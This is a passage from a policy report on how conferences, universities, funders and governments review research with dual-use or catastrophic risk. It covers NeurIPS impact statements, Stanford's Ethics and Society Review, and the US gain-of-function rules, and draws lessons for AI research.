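The 15% figure depends on a fairly strict definition. Authors counted only if they disclosed a vulnerability to the company concerned, restricted access to their software for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Authors who kept their code private without giving a reason did not count, though some may have done so as a precaution. On the most generous assumptions, Happe and Cito put the share with some countermeasure at 70%.

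Authors who recognised dual use were more likely to offer defenders at least some advice. Seven of their 31 papers reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the 23 papers whose authors did not recognise dual use, but with so few papers that difference could be chance. Nine papers described bypassing the safeguards of a commercial language model, and none mentioned reporting this to the company. The study measured only what authors wrote, so some may have told the company without saying so in the paper.

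The 4% in the last row of the table matters most for catastrophic risk. An agent that calls someone else's language model becomes more capable whenever that model improves, even if its authors never change the code again. Only two papers acknowledged that these improvements could also make abuse worse.

Most of these papers predate the 2026 ethics rules at security conferences, so the study cannot show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito are sceptical because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing harms instead of preventing them.

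### Ethics at security conferences

Security conferences have gone further than AI conferences in making authors write about ethics. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied the four leading security conferences, including USENIX Security and CCS. They searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for ethics-related keywords, read 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers. The keywords were almost absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22% of papers. The study counted any paper that contained even one such phrase. Part of the rise may come from growth in research with human subjects, where ethics approval is routine.

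Interviewees often linked the formal rules to scandal. Nine mentioned a 2021 paper whose authors had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. IEEE S&P, the conference that had accepted the paper, and USENIX Security set up ethics committees the following year. One senior interviewee thought the paper had only sped up a change already under way. Still, a field that tightens its rules only after a scandal will act too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

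USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, this surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of more than 20% in the first submission cycle, mainly because the sections were missing. Interviewees said that rules differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Several feared that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as authors asking a language model to write the section. They also saw the lack of ethics education as a major obstacle. The 20 interviews show the range of opinion among security researchers, but not how common each view is.

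### Why the statements were weak

Weak incentives are the best-supported explanation. In 2020 a poor impact statement could not by itself get a paper rejected, so authors had little to gain from writing a good one. In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. The drop in 2021 also fits this explanation, but NeurIPS made separate statements optional and began counting them towards the page limit in the same year, so it is impossible to say which change mattered more.

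Authors interpreted the 2020 requirement in very different ways, which is some evidence that they lacked guidance. Some considered only immediate effects, such as those in the next six months, and others wrote about whether people could reproduce their results. A few closely followed the four prompts in the paper template, which suggests that authors will answer a specific question if a conference asks one.

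Prunkl and colleagues also cite a British trial in which a research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposals. Most listed minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said they did not know what methods to use and felt "out of their depth". Yet guidance had a limited effect at NeurIPS. In 2021 the conference gave authors examples of harm and asked how they would reduce it, but only 11% of the sampled statements proposed a way to do so.

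The evidence for missing expertise is weaker. Only 16% of respondents to the 2020 survey had asked anyone outside for help. In the nanoscience trial, the applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, but those applicants may already have been more interested in the subject. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, of whom seven had received ethics training, including only two of the ten junior researchers. None of these studies compares statements by trained and untrained authors.

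Bias and pressure from employers are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Prunkl and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks, and that researchers may talk themselves into a favorable view of their own work. If companies discouraged their researchers from writing about harm at all, papers written entirely in industry should have a higher opt-out rate. In the 2020 data their rate was slightly lower, at 7% compared with 11% for purely academic papers. This is only weak evidence against such pressure, since just eight industry papers opted out and researchers can write a long statement that still avoids an awkward subject.

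Impact statements from purely American teams averaged 182 words, and those from purely Chinese teams averaged 135. Ashurst and colleagues suggest attitudes to ethics, company policies and the difficulty of writing in English as possible reasons, but they have no data for choosing among them.

Authors may also find it too hard to predict the effects of their research. Prunkl and colleagues point out that even social scientists who specialise in predicting the effects of technology find it difficult. The high opt-out rate among theorists fits this explanation, but NeurIPS had also allowed them to opt out. If difficulty is the main problem, stronger incentives would make authors write more about catastrophic risk without making them better at judging it.

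## Review by universities and funders before research begins

Universities and funders can review a project before researchers run an experiment or publish anything. They have more leverage than a conference, since researchers may need a university's approval or a funder's money to start. But under US rules, institutional review boards (IRBs) are supposed to disregard the harm that new knowledge might eventually do, and most funders ask mainly about benefits.

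### What an IRB decides

An IRB can approve a study, refuse it or require changes. US boards follow the Common Rule, a regulation for human-subjects research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Under the health department's version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (HHS, 2021), a board must check that researchers have minimised the risks to subjects. It must also check that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. For a sleeping pill trial, a board might ask researchers to lower the dose or leave out people who drive at night.

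A human subject is, roughly, a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Most AI research has no such subjects. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR*, a paper on a review scheme at Stanford University, that IRBs like Stanford's do not count a project as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. Researchers could do all the work in the invented protein, training and agent papers without ever applying to an IRB.

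Even when a study reaches an institutional review board (IRB), one provision of the Common Rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), excludes most catastrophic risks from review. Under it, IRBs "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within their responsibility. Stanford University's web page *Ethics & Society Review* notes that people generally take this to mean that IRBs should decline to review risks to society.

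The example suggests one reason for the rule, which is that board members who disliked cash payments to the poor could otherwise block a trial of them for fear that it would succeed and change the law. Stanford University also concedes that worries about overreach are not unreasonable, because almost every action carries some risk of harm. If boards could count any distant consequence, they could therefore refuse almost any study.

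Under the rule, an IRB counts the importance of new knowledge in a study's favour but does not count the danger of that knowledge against it. If a team asked 100 untrained volunteers to carry out a laboratory procedure with help from a chatbot, the IRB would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether they might hurt themselves. It should not consider that the published results might show a terrorist which chatbot to use.

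SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on human research, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that IRBs try to minimise a study's risks to living people who are likely to be exposed to them, even if they are not its subjects. That would help the housemates of a volunteer who has been given a live virus. The recommendation does not clearly cover people harmed years later by someone using the published findings, and it does not apply to projects that never go to an IRB.

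Other researchers have proposed changing IRBs so that they address harms to groups. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that the team behind the Stanford scheme shares this concern but disagrees with the solution. Bernstein and colleagues had earlier pointed out that a new panel outside the IRB system has the advantage of being able to change its methods as it learns, while federal regulation fixes much of what an IRB does.

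### How Stanford ties grants to a review of risks

Funders have long asked researchers about the effects of their work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". But Prunkl and colleagues observe that funders' criteria tend to mention only public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants have little reason to disclose possible dangers.

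In 2020, Stanford began to require a discussion of harm from researchers who wanted grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The scheme is called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), and it works as follows:

1. **Statement.** Applicants describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design applies them. The template from Stanford ESR suggests no more than a page to start with.
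2. **Merit review.** HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund.
3. **Panel.** At least two academics read each proposal, one from a relevant field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
4. **Exchange.** Every team receives the comments, and the panel asks some teams to reply. Those teams answer in writing and can commit to specific changes. The exchange takes one to two weeks, though some teams go through more than one round.
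5. **Release of funds.** The panel sends HAI its recommendation. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money only after the review is complete.

Bernstein and colleagues added the second part of the statement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Researchers writing NeurIPS impact statements often did much the same. The ESR prompt also includes a question about what happens when someone else builds on the applicants' work, or when a company they do not control copies it. This question is useful for assessing catastrophic risk because the people who misuse a method or scale it up may have no connection with its inventors.

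### The first 41 proposals

In its first year the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the seed grants, or 39% of the proposals. Three of the seed grants went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whose proposals the panel had not sent back would do so only if a funder required it. Overall, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, with a wide 95% confidence interval (37% to 77%) because there were so few respondents.

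The review's effect looked smaller in interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name something specific they had changed. One team working on sensors in buildings reorganised its research around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence their work later. One said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which the team had already finished.

These results are self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review. Some researchers had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The survey also left out the six large grants, which the panel had questioned most consistently.

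Still, the review made people think about harm when they might not have otherwise. Almost none of the interviewees had been through a structured ethics review of this kind before. One engineer said that because the panel would read the proposal and nobody wanted to be embarrassed by missing an obvious harm, the team reasoned that it should spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology. The panel gave researchers a stronger incentive to look for harms than NeurIPS did in 2020.

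For 26 of the 35 seed grants, the panel also raised at least one issue that was not in the applicant's statement. The table lists the most common subjects.

| Subject | Raised by researchers (of 35) | Added by panel (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Involving a wider range of people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
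| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues into 14 themes, none of which was catastrophic harm. Such harm would have fallen under dual use or harm to society, but their examples for those themes were mass surveillance by an authoritarian government and jobs lost to automation. Loss of control over an AI system would have been even harder to fit into a theme.

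Several researchers complained that the panel had not told them how serious each problem was. A medical researcher said the hard part was working out how important a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it. The panel's ratings from 1 to 5 were a rough measure of seriousness, but the panel did not share them with applicants. Each rating covered a whole project, so sharing it would not have shown which risks were most serious. A team with one grave risk and four minor ones could therefore receive five comments that looked much alike.

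One of the first-year cases concerned marginal risk. A team wanted to build models that interpret satellite images for sustainability research. The researchers recognised that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance, but argued that those governments could already collect the data to train their own. The panel pointed out that the researchers were assuming malicious users would find other datasets more attractive, and suggested gathering evidence on how people in each area were already under surveillance. It did not require a reply. Leaving such an assumption untested would be much riskier for a project that could help someone make a weapon.

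### The programme since 2021

The ESR is still running. By November 2024 it had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) response to the NSF. The criteria for Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* included the ESR panel's recommendations. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, with applications due by 18 August 2026, required an ethics and society review as well as a scientific one.

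Deliberate misuse has become one of the most common concerns. In the 2024 figures, it came up in 61% of HAI projects, behind bias at 80% and just ahead of worsening inequality at 60%. In the first year, researchers or panellists raised dual use in at most 18 of the 35 seed grants, or 51%. The ESR team may have defined its categories differently by 2024, which could explain part of the rise.

The case closest to catastrophic risk was a proposal for software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While reading the examples in the ESR prompt, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and encouraged the researchers to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded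 that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then began developing a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

A short list of examples led the researchers to notice a grave danger in their own project before they had built anything. It also helped that the danger was easy to recognise once pointed out, and that the team was willing to look into it. The case is weaker evidence that the panel can solve such problems, because the researchers had to look elsewhere for advice and found none that was good enough.

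If no feasible precaution is enough for the level of risk, the ESR explains its objection to the researchers and informs the funder. Stanford HAI did not say how often this had happened.

The ESR's record cannot show whether its panel would catch a project with catastrophic risk, because the panel may never have seen one. If one AI proposal in 1,000 carried such a risk, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of 160 proposals did.

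### Review in the EU and Germany

The EU and Germany have also set up reviews that cover more than risks to human subjects. The table compares them with an IRB and the ESR. Separate rules apply to some research on dangerous pathogens.

| Body | Who must submit? | What triggers closer scrutiny? | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US IRB | Researchers who study human subjects | Risks to the subjects | Yes |
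| Stanford's ESR | Applicants to participating grant programmes | The panel's level of concern | No; it can advise the funder to refuse the grant |
| EU ethics appraisal | All applicants complete a checklist | An issue that applicants declare or reviewers find | It can lead the EU to refuse or end funding |
| German committees for security-relevant research | Mainly researchers who see a serious risk in their own work | Possible direct misuse that would do serious harm | Usually not; they advise |

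The EU process covers far more research than Stanford's. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the process under the EU's 2014–2020 research programme. Every applicant filled in a checklist of ethics issues and had to explain any they declared. Every proposal in line for funding then went through ethics review, usually after the scientific evaluation. At the European Research Council, staff first checked proposals that raised no immediate issue to see whether they needed a full screening. In the programme for researchers' training and mobility, most proposals in line for funding went to screening automatically. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment.

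The Horizon 2020 checklist asked about human subjects, animals, personal data and possible misuse of the results. An applicant with the protein paper's model would therefore have had to address toxins. An applicant with the training paper's method could plausibly have answered that it posed no particular danger of misuse, and staff might have had little reason to disagree. If a project does turn out to be ethically unacceptable, the EU must reject or terminate it under the regulation for Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021.

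Germany's system gives researchers more of the responsibility. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. The committees are open to every field, including computing. They mainly consider work that others could directly misuse to seriously harm, for example, life, health, freedom or the environment. A researcher who sees such a risk can ask the local committee for an opinion. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and may suggest conditions, but the researcher normally remains responsible for the decision.

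This is closer to a test for catastrophic risk than anything in the Common Rule, because it starts from how serious the harm could be. But the word "directly" excludes much of the research that could speed up progress towards uncontrollable AI. Making neural networks cheaper to train does not directly harm anyone, and an AI agent that escapes its operators' control is not misuse. The system also depends on researchers to recognise the danger. A biologist who works with toxins probably will, but an engineer who has never heard that people could lose control of AI has no reason to contact the committee.

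### What early review gains and loses

The main advantage of early review is that researchers can still change the design. If a funder had reviewed the protein paper as a proposal, it could have asked the team to leave data on toxins out of the training set or to budget for managed access. By the time conference reviewers see the paper, the team has already trained the model.

Early review is also better for information hazards, because only a few people read a grant proposal and a panel can discuss a dangerous idea without publicising it. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends that researchers publish the results they expect, including the effects on society, before they start, to encourage them to think ahead. This would create a useful record of what researchers foresaw for most projects, but it would remove the advantage of early review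 for the few that are dangerous, by advertising them before anyone had worked out how to make them safer.

The main disadvantage of reviewing research before it begins is that nobody knows the results yet. A proposal for the agent paper would describe software that runs its own experiments, but a panel could not tell whether the software would improve a language model or fail at its first task. A conference reviewer would at least have test results. Researchers also discover dangers they were not looking for, which no review of the original plan could have caught.

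Because of this uncertainty, early review is better suited to cheap precautions than to refusals, unless the danger is obvious from the plan. Suppose a panel receives 100 proposals for AI agents, and two of them will lead to something dangerous, but it cannot tell which two. If it asks every team to spend $10,000 on an isolated test system, the total cost is $1 million, or $500,000 for each dangerous project. That is cheap if isolation has even a small chance of preventing a disaster. If the panel refuses all 100, it also blocks 98 harmless projects, some of which might have been very useful.

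Some of the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about refusals. In the survey, nobody moderately or strongly disagreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. But in the interviews, five of the 11 who supported this power wanted the panel to prioritise discussion, and several engineers were wary of the power. One argued that ethical concerns about a result can make the research more important, since someone will do it anyway. This is a good argument for studying how an existing technology might fail, but it is weaker when the research would create the danger, because a delay might give others time to prepare a defence.

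Checking again during the project would catch some of what early review misses. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and that a review afterwards should complement it. An IRB already requires researchers to amend their protocol if the design changes. Bernstein and colleagues planned a lighter check for the ESR, with a brief update in each project's annual report to the funder. But a team could find a dangerous capability and release the code well before its next report was due, so requiring teams to report such findings immediately would suit this kind of risk better.

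A schedule of reviews doesn't help if researchers can avoid the reviewer. Bernstein and colleagues answer worries about academic freedom by noting that researchers who fail the ESR can still look for money elsewhere. But this also means that a dangerous project can go ahead with a different funder, and a company that pays for its own AI research doesn't need a grant at all.

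## How the life sciences review research that could cause a pandemic

Researchers in the life sciences have less room to avoid review because the US government attaches the same safety rules to all its funding for the field. The government has reviewed individual projects with dangerous pathogens since 2012. The system grew out of a dispute over two bird flu papers, which government advisers examined only after the researchers had finished the experiments and submitted the papers to journals.

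### The bird flu papers of 2011

According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people it infected in the early 2000s. It rarely passed from one person to another, but scientists feared that it would evolve to spread more easily. Two teams looked for genetic changes that would allow this, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams made viruses that spread more easily between mammals. Fouchier's virus passed through the air between ferrets, which many flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

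Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, then recommended against publishing the two papers. The board worried that the details, including the specific genetic changes, would help someone build a weapon. In early 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted more than eight months. The board dropped its objection after the authors revised their papers, and both came out in 2012.

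Reviewers had few good choices by the time they saw the manuscripts. The viruses already existed, so refusing to publish would not have made an accident in either laboratory less likely. The audience in Malta had already heard the main result. Any potential attacker could also learn from months of public argument which two papers to look for, an example of an attention hazard.

The government could have objected much earlier, because it funded the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both projects to a single award from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. A reviewer of the proposals could have asked whether a safer experiment would find the same genetic markers.

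Even with a finished manuscript, the board would have struggled to judge the marginal risk. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus had already appeared in natural strains, but not all in the same strain. A supporter could argue that the warning was valuable because natural strains were already evolving toward this combination, while a critic could reply that nobody had known the combination before.

### Rules based on lists

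In March 2012, during the pause, the U.S. government began to move review to an earlier stage. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) required agencies to check whether the research they funded or conducted with certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins was "dual-use research of concern", meaning that someone could directly misuse its results to do serious and widespread harm. A second policy in 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own role in the review.

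In 2014, the White House imposed a moratorium on "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*). Such research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The deliberations that followed the moratorium ended with new guidance in 2017.

The U.S. government combined and extended these rules in its *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), issued on 6 May 2024 to take effect a year later. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, research fell into Category 1 if it used a listed agent or toxin and researchers could reasonably expect it to produce a listed outcome. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which researchers have modified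 in ways that make a pandemic more likely.

Category 1 covered only research that involved both a listed agent and a specified outcome. Developing a diagnostic test for a listed bacterium would normally have fallen outside it, as would making an unlisted microbe resistant to drugs.

Under NIH's plans, researchers who thought their work might belong in either category would have taken it to an institutional review entity, a committee at their own institution that reviews dangerous pathogen research and is separate from an IRB. The funding agency would then have made the final decision about Category 1.

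COGR, an association of US research institutions, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on institutions. But a list at least makes the first step quick, since biologists know which organisms they keep in their labs. However, it covers only the dangers that someone has already thought to include.

### From the 2025 order to the end of 2026

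Institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy when the White House intervened a day before it was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14292, directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

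| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | The White House issues the executive order |
| 7 May 2025 | NIH withdraws its plans for the 2024 policy and stops accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research |
| 18 June 2025 | NIH announces terminations and suspensions of existing projects |
| 20 July 2026 | The government completes its replacement policy |
| 28 July 2026 | NIH announces the policy but keeps the projects it has flagged on hold |
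| 18 October 2026 | Deadline for setting up a federal review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Deadline for funding agencies to issue guidance |
| 16 January 2027 | Deadline for institutions to set up their committees |

In its *Implementation Update* of May 2025, NIH asked researchers to check their own work for anything that met the order's definition. In June, NIH said it would not accept requests for exceptions. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

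The ban therefore came well before the procedure for deciding what it covers. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when agencies have issued guidance and the federal review body exists. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, includes no such guidance from NIH and describes the flagged projects as still paused. A team whose work NIH flagged by mistake in mid-2025 could have waited well over a year for a review that might clear it.

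### A proposal's path under the 2026 policy

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the list of agents with a very broad definition. It covers almost any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Reviewers ask whether the research could lead to one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
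- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has been eradicated or is extinct

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. This threshold is far below a million deaths, and a crop disease could meet it without killing anyone.

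The government refuses to fund research that seeks or achieves one of these results, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. If a result is only a potential one, the project can receive federal money after a review concludes that it is outside the ban. The process has five main steps:

1. **Declaration.** The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and confirms the decision in writing. The institution certifies it.
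2. **First analysis.** If the project may qualify, the researcher and the institutional review entity compare its risks with its benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
3. **Full assessment.** If an agency is considering the project for funding, the researcher and committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that they stay outside the ban. It also sets out safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on access to the laboratory and advance notice to journals.
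4. **Federal review.** A single independent body, with members from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The funding agency makes the decision.
5. **Supervision.** The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

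The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no concern. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. This gives researchers a much stronger reason to look for danger than a conference checklist does. The 24-hour rule also covers dangers that appear only during the work.

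The line between "substantial" and merely potential risk can determine whether the government will fund a project. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its modified virus will spread more easily. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and 5% probably qualifies. But if 5% is also substantial, the government won't fund the project at all. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) relays a news report that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about such vague wording. The definition of the mitigation plan is also confusing, because it excludes plans for carrying out potential gain-of-function research, even though the government can fund such research after review.

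Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) object for a different reason. They say that limiting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 experiments. On that reading, the government would now refuse those proposals before anyone made a virus, but health agencies would not get the genetic markers either.

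Journals remain a weak point. The government says editors "could consider" stricter review for potentially dangerous manuscripts, but does not require it. If a hazardous result gets past the earlier checks, an editor may face much the same choices as editors did in 2011.

The policy also mostly exempts research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning such work. The model in the invented protein paper could therefore be trained and released without any of the five steps, unless its developers worked with a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The developers would decide whether to use managed access. The policy would apply only when someone asked for federal money to make a dangerous agent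 that the model had designed.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

A committee that compares risks with benefits needs some idea of how large the risk is. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate for this kind of research in 2014. It multiplies three numbers:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

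Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, to estimate a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year) that a worker would catch the pathogen. They put the chance that such an infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or roughly one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

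For the last number, they estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis of the ethics of such work, quotes a summary that gives the result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that range use the high probability, 0.1%, so the bottom combines it with the low death toll. Using the low probability, 0.01%, with the low death toll gives 200 expected deaths.

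An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is an average over a very long period. In almost every year nobody dies, but very rarely millions do.

When Lipsitch and Inglesby used a second set of records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, their estimate of the chance of a pandemic rose to between 0.05% and 0.6% per full-time worker per year. The chance would be higher for a laboratory with ten such workers, so the choice of records alone can change the estimate more than tenfold.

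### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier started from the same data but took account of the special precautions in his own H5N1 research. He calculated that an accident would cause a pandemic only once every 33 billion years. The table shows the expected deaths per year from one laboratory under each estimate.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | If it kills 2 million | If it kills 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high: 0.1% | 2,000 | 1.4 million |
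| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low: 0.01% | 200 | 140,000 |
| Fouchier: 1 in 33 billion | 0.00006 | 0.04 |

Fouchier's estimate of how often a pandemic would happen is between 3.3 million and 33 million times lower than the other side's. The gap comes from how much he lowered the probability of an escape to allow for his precautions. The raw accident records can't explain it, since both sides used them, and neither can the death toll, which Fouchier's figure doesn't include.

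He had a reasonable point, because a laboratory with unusually good precautions should be safer than average. But a reduction of that size is equivalent to about seven safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold and never fail for the same reason. Real safeguards often fail together. For example, a worker who hides an exposure out of embarrassment may miss treatment, avoid quarantine and go home to a family. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year of a failure that defeats every safeguard and starts a pandemic, the total risk would be 33,000 times Fouchier's figure, however good each safeguard was by itself.

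Experience cannot confirm a risk estimate as low as Fouchier's. Even if the true risk of causing a pandemic were 0.01% per laboratory-year, 100 laboratories like his would have a 37% chance of operating for a century without causing one.

A third estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Gryphon Scientific, Ritterson and Casagrande's firm, assessed gain-of-function research for NIH during the moratorium. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in this US research would cause a pandemic. The article assumes that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, which would make the worldwide figure 0.008% to 0.4%.

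For comparison, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, these laboratories would have a combined risk of about 0.14% to 1.4% a year. The two ranges overlap, although they do not cover exactly the same research. Over ten years at the same rate, the laboratories would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing at least one pandemic.

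None of these figures include deliberate misuse. The article on cost-effective biosecurity doubles its estimate to account for misuse, because Gryphon judged it about as serious as accidents. This doubling is the weakest step in the calculation, since nobody can infer an attacker's plans from records of laboratory infections.

A committee may be able to make a good decision without settling how large the risk is. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw on the Nuremberg Code, a founding document of research ethics, to argue that an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its benefits to humanity are large enough and researchers could not get them by safer means. The second condition is easier to check. If a safer experiment would answer the same question, a committee can prefer it whether the original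 risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### What carries over to AI research

That question about safer means is probably the easiest part of the system to use for AI. A funder could ask whether the experiment in the invented agent paper would reveal as much if it were run on an isolated computer or with a weaker language model. The funder would not need to know the probability of disaster to ask this.

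A list of dangerous agents would be much harder to copy for AI research, because H5N1 is a particular virus with known properties, while a new training method may work on any neural network. A list of outcomes is more promising. For example, a form could ask whether a project is likely to produce software that copies itself to other computers without permission, or a model that gives untrained people effective help with a weapon. These questions would be harder to overlook than a general request to discuss effects on society, but the truthful answer to both could still be "no" for the training paper.

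Physical containment also carries over only in part to AI research. While researchers are testing an AI agent, they can disconnect its computer from outside networks, much as a virologist keeps a pathogen in a sealed laboratory. But publishing a virology paper does not give readers the virus, and recreating it would take materials, equipment and skill. The agent paper comes with working software that anyone with a computer and an account with the right company can run. Releasing code or a model is therefore closer to handing out the organism than to describing it.

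Accident records may be the most valuable thing biology has and AI research lacks. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Accidents led to a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the 1970s and to SARS outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that US laboratories filed 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. This is only mildly reassuring about influenza, because many dangerous pathogens, unlike influenza, do not pass easily between people.

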